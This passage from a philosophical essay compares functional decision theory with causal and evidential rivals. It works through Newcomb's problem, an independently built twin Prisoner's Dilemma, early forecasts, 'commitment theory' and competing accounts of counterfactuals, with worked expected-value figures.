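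- It could be the value of a mathematical function. A different value would change every process that computes the function, whatever its history. This is what FDT asks the agent to suppose, but the supposition is not causal.

The equivalence with FDT is therefore exact only if the output is the value of a function. A causal decision theorist who accepts this also accepts FDT's non-causal link. If she instead treats the output as a feature of the program, her theory remains causal, but it matches FDT only when the copies were made after the change.

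One of FDT's defenders has pointed out another problem with the claim about source code. An FDT agent determines what her fixed algorithm returns, but she does not choose which algorithm to have.

### The verdicts side by side

The table compares FDT with policy-CDT and global CDT. For global CDT, it lists separate verdicts on the act and on the disposition, assuming the agent has the disposition from the earliest possible time. In the first three rows, the agent has her policy before the predictor makes his forecast.

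| Case | FDT | Policy-CDT | Global CDT: act | Global CDT: disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Transparent Newcomb, million visible | One box | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Parfit's Hitchhiker, in town | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| XOR Blackmail | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Smoking Lesion | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
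| Prisoner's Dilemma, copied after she has her policy | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, twin built independently | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Newcomb's problem, forecast before she has her policy | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |

In MacDermott and colleagues' analysis, policy-CDT defects against a copy that only shares the agent's source code. In the table's first Prisoner's Dilemma, someone copies the agent after she has her policy, so her policy helps cause the copy's policy. The table also assumes that neither prisoner can tell which of them is the original.

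In XOR Blackmail and the Smoking Lesion, the theories agree about everything. In four other rows, FDT's verdict matches global CDT's verdict on the disposition, and the theories disagree only about the act. These rows support MacAskill's belief that global CDT can provide what people want from FDT. In the last two rows, however, FDT disagrees with policy-CDT and with both of global CDT's verdicts.

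### A twin with no shared history

Suppose that engineers on two planets that have never been in contact each build a program to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against the other. One program is the agent, and she cares only about her own payoff. She has no information about the other program but is 90% sure that it computes the same function as she does, for the same reason that calculator makers anywhere would arrive at the same rules of addition. If it computes a different function, she thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Couriers later collect both choices and deliver the usual payoffs. The planets may share a distant past, but nothing in it made the programs alike.

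Under FDT, the agent supposes that the function returns a different output wherever it runs:

Cooperate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $950,000

Defect: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × (0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000) = $51,000

Under CDT, she holds the twin's choice fixed. If she expects to cooperate, she is 95% sure that the twin will cooperate as well:

Cooperate: 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000

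Defect: 0.95 × $1,001,000 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $951,000

Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever probability she gives to the twin's cooperating.

Evaluating her disposition does not change this result. Even if her disposition had been different since the day her engineer began work, the program on the other planet would be the same, and so would the 95%. A disposition to defect is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the starting time. Policy-CDT gives the same answer because her policy has no causal effect on the twin's. FDT ranks the two policies in the opposite order, so it differs from Policy-CDT in substance.

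It matters that the programs receive no reports about each other. If a courier had compared them and told both players that the programs matched, the twin would have heard this because her program was the same. A disposition to cooperate with an exact match could then have benefited her through ordinary causation.

The de dicto reading that Kocurek defends does not restore cooperation, for the same reason as with the two programmers who never met. It works in Newcomb's problem because, as he puts it, the algorithm's output is a "common cause" of the decision and the forecast, and nothing like that connects the two planets. With δ̂ for whichever algorithm she has:

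P(the twin cooperates ‖ δ̂ returns "defect") = 0.95

This is the probability that CDT uses, so the de dicto reading also recommends defecting.

She could restore the case for cooperating by meeting the condition of Counterfactual Robustness, but her supposition would then be impossible. Alternatively, she could suppose that the algorithm the two programs share, whatever it is, had returned "defect". This is true in some possible worlds, because both engineers might have written something else. But the supposition changes two unconnected programs at once, and an agent who wants to know what depends on her has no reason to do that unless she already accepts FDT's view of what does.

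*Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full statement of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms, although the classic problems don't require one. The independent twin case, which most clearly distinguishes FDT from its causal rivals, does require one and so depends on the least developed part of FDT.

### A forecast that came first

In the other case where the approaches differ, a predictor makes his prediction and fills the boxes before the agent is born. He simulates how she will grow up and how she will reason about Newcomb's problem, and he is right 99% of the time. Years later, she considers such problems for the first time, forms a policy, and is then offered the boxes.

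On FDT, the forecast depends on her function just as it would if the predictor had studied her yesterday, so taking one box is still worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. On global CDT, the predictor is like the one who examined a program the day before it rewrote itself. A disposition that begins after the forecast cannot affect the money, so being disposed to take both boxes is worth $1,000 more than being disposed to take one. Policy-CDT gives the same result, because she formed her policy too late to affect the forecast.

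The separation is less complete than it is for the independent twin, where there is no earlier common cause to evaluate. Here, the agent's genes and upbringing influenced both the simulation and her choice, and global CDT can evaluate those too. By its standard, having genes that lead people to take one box is worth $990,000. So global CDT favours having those genes, but it does not favour one-boxing in anything she can choose.

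Schwarz describes a case with the same timing in which following FDT makes the agent's life worse. She is deciding whether to have children and is sure that having them would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. She would rather live miserably than not exist. Say that a happy life is worth 100 to her, a miserable one 10 and not existing 0. Let *q* be her probability that her father's choice came from the same function, and assume that otherwise he would have had her anyway:

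Have children: 10

Have none: (1 − *q*) × 100

FDT recommends having children if *q* is above 0.9. As in Bomb, the agent sets aside something she already knows, in this case that she exists. CDT recommends having none, because she exists whatever she does now. Global CDT also favours a disposition to have none, since no disposition of hers could have affected her father. Schwarz concludes that FDT's recommendations depend on more than the effects of the agent's own dispositions.

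A commenter objected that the story is inconsistent if father and child are certain to make the same choice, because every ancestor would need a parent who reasoned the same way. Schwarz replied that he meant the match to be likely, not certain.

Forecasts this early may be very rare in practice. According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, nobody has been predicting people closely enough for the timing of the forecast to matter to them. A program is more exposed to early forecasts, because someone could have kept an old copy of its code.

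### One game or two

MacAskill writes that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, because most of the argument for it concerns decision procedures. But if FDT only ranked procedures, a causal decision theorist who ranked procedures should rank them the same way. She does not, because by her standard the best procedure for meeting the independent twin is one that defects.

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, also suspects that much of the dispute over updatelessness is a "semantic disagreement" about what decision theory is for (*Christiano decision theory excerpt*). People who build AI systems want to know how to make decisions so that they can encode the method in a machine. He thinks people don't really disagree about that question once it is stated precisely. Even causal decision theorists, he says, would advise against building an AI that uses CDT, because the consequences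 would be bad.

Christiano limits this diagnosis to updatelessness and treats the choice between EDT and CDT as a separate question on which people are uncertain. Even as advice to designers, the approaches agree only in part. A causal decision theorist who rejected CDT for her machine would build son-of-CDT instead, which would defect against the independent twin. A designer who followed FDT and thought the designer on the other planet reasoned as she did would build a machine that cooperated.

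In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a correspondent offers another diagnosis. He thinks that nobody's decision theory is at fault and that people have failed to formalise problems that contain very accurate predictors. Once they formalise such a problem with interventions on the algorithm instead of the act, he says, everything else follows. But a causal decision theorist can agree with an FDT agent about every physical fact in the problem and its probability, and still object to intervening on the algorithm. The correspondent has identified where the two sides disagree, but he has not shown that either misunderstands the problem.

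### Commitment theory

The July 2026 essay on commitment theory proposes to end the stalemate by giving the subject a new name. Its author asks readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to bind themselves to do beforehand. Decision theory would continue to study which choices are rational, while commitment theory would study what the great commitment covers, or how people should "force [their] future selves to be irrational". In Bomb, an agent who has made the commitment takes Left out of loyalty to her past self, and nobody has to call this rational. The author claims that the approach gives the same practical advice as FDT without talk of changing the past, but does not regard it as the final truth and thinks the metaphysical questions are ultimately unavoidable.

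The essay describes the great commitment as tautologically good, which is an overstatement. By CDT's standard, the best commitment excludes forecasts that are already complete, as son-of-CDT does, but the great commitment includes them. The great commitment also does not settle what to do about the independent twin, because an agent who reasons causally would never have wanted to bind herself to cooperate with that twin.

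The author also argues that commitment theory is better than global CDT, for two reasons. First, it keeps FDT's insight as a single instruction, while global CDT evaluates each kind of thing separately. The second reason concerns counterfactual mugging, in which a policy of paying $100 on tails would have earned $10,000 on heads. If the coin is deterministic, heads could never have happened, so once the agent has learned that the coin landed tails, global CDT gives heads no weight, even in evaluating her disposition.

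This is right about an agent who evaluates the disposition after learning the result. Suppose she has seen tails and asks how much it was worth to have been disposed to pay since before the toss. If the toss was chancy, she can arguably use the chances before the toss, which give the familiar $4,950. If it was deterministic, the coin would still have landed tails given the same history and laws, so the disposition was worth −$100. But if she evaluates the disposition before learning the result, it is worth $4,950 to her in both cases, because she doesn't know how the coin will land.

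The objection is stronger when a digit of pi replaces the coin. The digit could never have been different, so the disposition is worth −$100 to anyone who already knows it. The disposition can have positive expected value only for an agent who has not worked out the digit and whose probabilities allow for mathematical ignorance. If she first hears of the game after calculating the digit, global CDT gives her no reason to pay. Global CDT therefore differs in substance from the updateless theories, but this counts as a failure only if she ought to pay, which a defender of global CDT denies.

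Wei Dai objected to the whole strategy in the discussion of the essay. He thought it gave up the word "rational" to make the advice easier to accept, and he considered the meaning of that word more important than the advice. He saw rationality as a core part of what people ought to do. He didn't think anyone should concede that people should make their future selves irrational before ruling out a more elegant account, on which they should always do what is rational. The author suggested that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai worried that this would win more agreement in the short run but leave the concept more fragmented.

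The hitchhiker's position in town supports Dai. She has to decide whether to hand over $1,000. A commitment theorist thinks her past commitment is a good enough reason to pay, and a defender of global CDT thinks it is no reason at all. They disagree about the same act under the same beliefs. This disagreement would remain even if both used "rational" only as a label for what CDT recommends and so agreed that paying is irrational.

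### Rival theories of counterfactuals

In an online discussion, Soares attributed the disagreement between CDT and FDT to their theories of counterfactuals, which he described as internally consistent but incompatible with each other. He is fairly confident that no argument would make a CDT agent want to adopt FDT's counterfactuals, or an FDT agent want to adopt CDT's. He also thinks that people have both intuitions and need some other way to decide between them.

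A reader asked whether the approaches just answer different questions. One question is what would happen if the agent's body moved differently, and the other is what would happen if her decision process gave a different result. She can accept both answers without contradiction, but she has to rank her options by one of them, and in Newcomb's problem they produce opposite rankings. The dispute is therefore about which supposition should guide choice, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on which conditionals were true. Some participants also doubted that people have the intuition behind FDT before someone argues them into it.

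Schwarz points out that if FDT's defenders disagreed with CDT's defenders only about what would happen if the agent took one box, FDT would be a special case of CDT with an unusual reading of "if". He thinks the blackmail cases rule this out. FDT favours refusing mostly because of what happens when no threat arrives, yet on any reading of "if", if the agent refused, there would be a threat for her to refuse. FDT therefore changes what the agent supposes, as well as what she allows to vary with that supposition.

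Brian Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) argues that a theory based on counterfactuals differs from causal decision theory proper and is better. One commenter on MacAskill's essay took Hedden's theory to be a version of FDT, but Gallow shows in his reply to Hedden that it is much closer to standard causal decision theory. Hedden's preferred formula is the one that Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper used, and his counterfactuals are the standard ones, which hold the forecast fixed.

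One of Hedden's objections concerns an agent who has an hour before dinner and can go for a walk or sit at home. She likes walking, and she would also like cake instead of jello, but the cook has already prepared the dessert. Going for the walk does not cause her to go for the walk, so a theory that counted only the effects of acts would seem to leave out her main reason for going. Gallow replies that causal decision theorists have always included the act itself in the outcome. If walking and cake are each worth 2 to her, and she thinks the two desserts equally likely, the calculation is:

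Walk: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3

Sit at home: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

Gallow finds that all the founders of CDT accepted counterfactual versions of it, even Brian Skyrms, who distrusted unanalysed counterfactuals. The founders kept the word "causal" partly so that people with different analyses of causal influence could hold the same theory. CDT's counterfactuals therefore always tracked causal influence, not causation in the sense that a throw causes a window to break.

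CDT and FDT both use counterfactuals but differ over what to hold fixed, so it is misleading to say that CDT uses causes and FDT uses counterfactuals. A defender of FDT could even claim that the agent does influence the forecast, and that FDT is CDT done properly. Gallow's account leaves some room for this. He says that if someone persuaded him that the laws of nature varied with his choice, on the causal reading, he would conclude that he influenced the laws. But the claim would require the agent to influence a twin on another planet, with no physical connection between them, and the twin to influence her in the same way, whereas causation is normally thought to run in only one direction. FDT's defenders could instead make the weaker claim that the forecast and the twin's choice depend on her function without her influencing either.

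Another of Hedden's cases shows that causal decision theorists disagree among themselves about the past. An all-knowing god offers the agent two bets on the proposition that the universe's initial state and laws entail that she will take bet A. She is almost certain that the laws are deterministic. If the proposition is true, bet A wins $1 and bet B wins $10. If it is false, bet A loses $10 and bet B loses $1. But the proposition can't be true if she takes bet B.

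Some causal theorists hold that if she had chosen differently, the distant past would have been different in microscopic ways. For them, taking A would make the proposition true, so A is worth $1, B is worth −$1, and she should take A. Others follow Lewis in holding the past fixed and supposing a small violation of the laws just before she acts. On their view, if she is actually going to take B, taking A instead would lose her $10. Let *p* be her probability that she will take A:

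A: *p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $10

B: −$1

A is better only if *p* is above 9/11, or about 0.82, so the advice depends on what she expects to do.

FDT lets the microscopic past vary with the agent's choice, as some causal theorists do. One of FDT's defenders describes a similar case, in which the agent gets $1,000,000 if the state of the universe a minute ago implied that she would now raise her hand, and $1,000 if she keeps her hand still. He thinks she should raise it. Those causal theorists still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because they hold the visible past fixed, including the forecast and the money, so letting the microscopic past vary is not enough to turn CDT into FDT.

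### Evidence instead of impossible suppositions

Updateless EDT comes closer to FDT than either causal theory does. In both separating cases, it gives the same figures as FDT.

The agent gets these results without deciding what makes two processes the same computation. MacDermott and colleagues explain that this question matters less to someone who reasons from evidence, because her decision is evidence about what similar agents decide elsewhere, and their decisions are evidence about hers. She only has to estimate how strong the correlation is. The two approaches are similar enough that a theory can be hard to classify. Dai intended his updateless theory to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues prefer to group it with FDT because both theories seem to rely on the same dependences.

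The match depends on ranking policies without updating on the observation. MacDermott and colleagues note that if both theories condition on the observation, they differ in XOR Blackmail, where ordinary EDT recommends paying.

By the test, FDT and updateless EDT do not differ in substance where their verdicts agree, although they justify those verdicts differently. Their verdicts appear to diverge on more than the poorly defined problems that MacDermott and colleagues have in mind. In Neal's case, a predictor sorts people into categories and keeps his method secret. The case is fully specified, and someone could set it up. If the predictor is 77% accurate, updateless EDT recommends taking one box, while FDT recommends taking both unless enough people in the agent's category reason as she does for the forecast to depend on her decision function.
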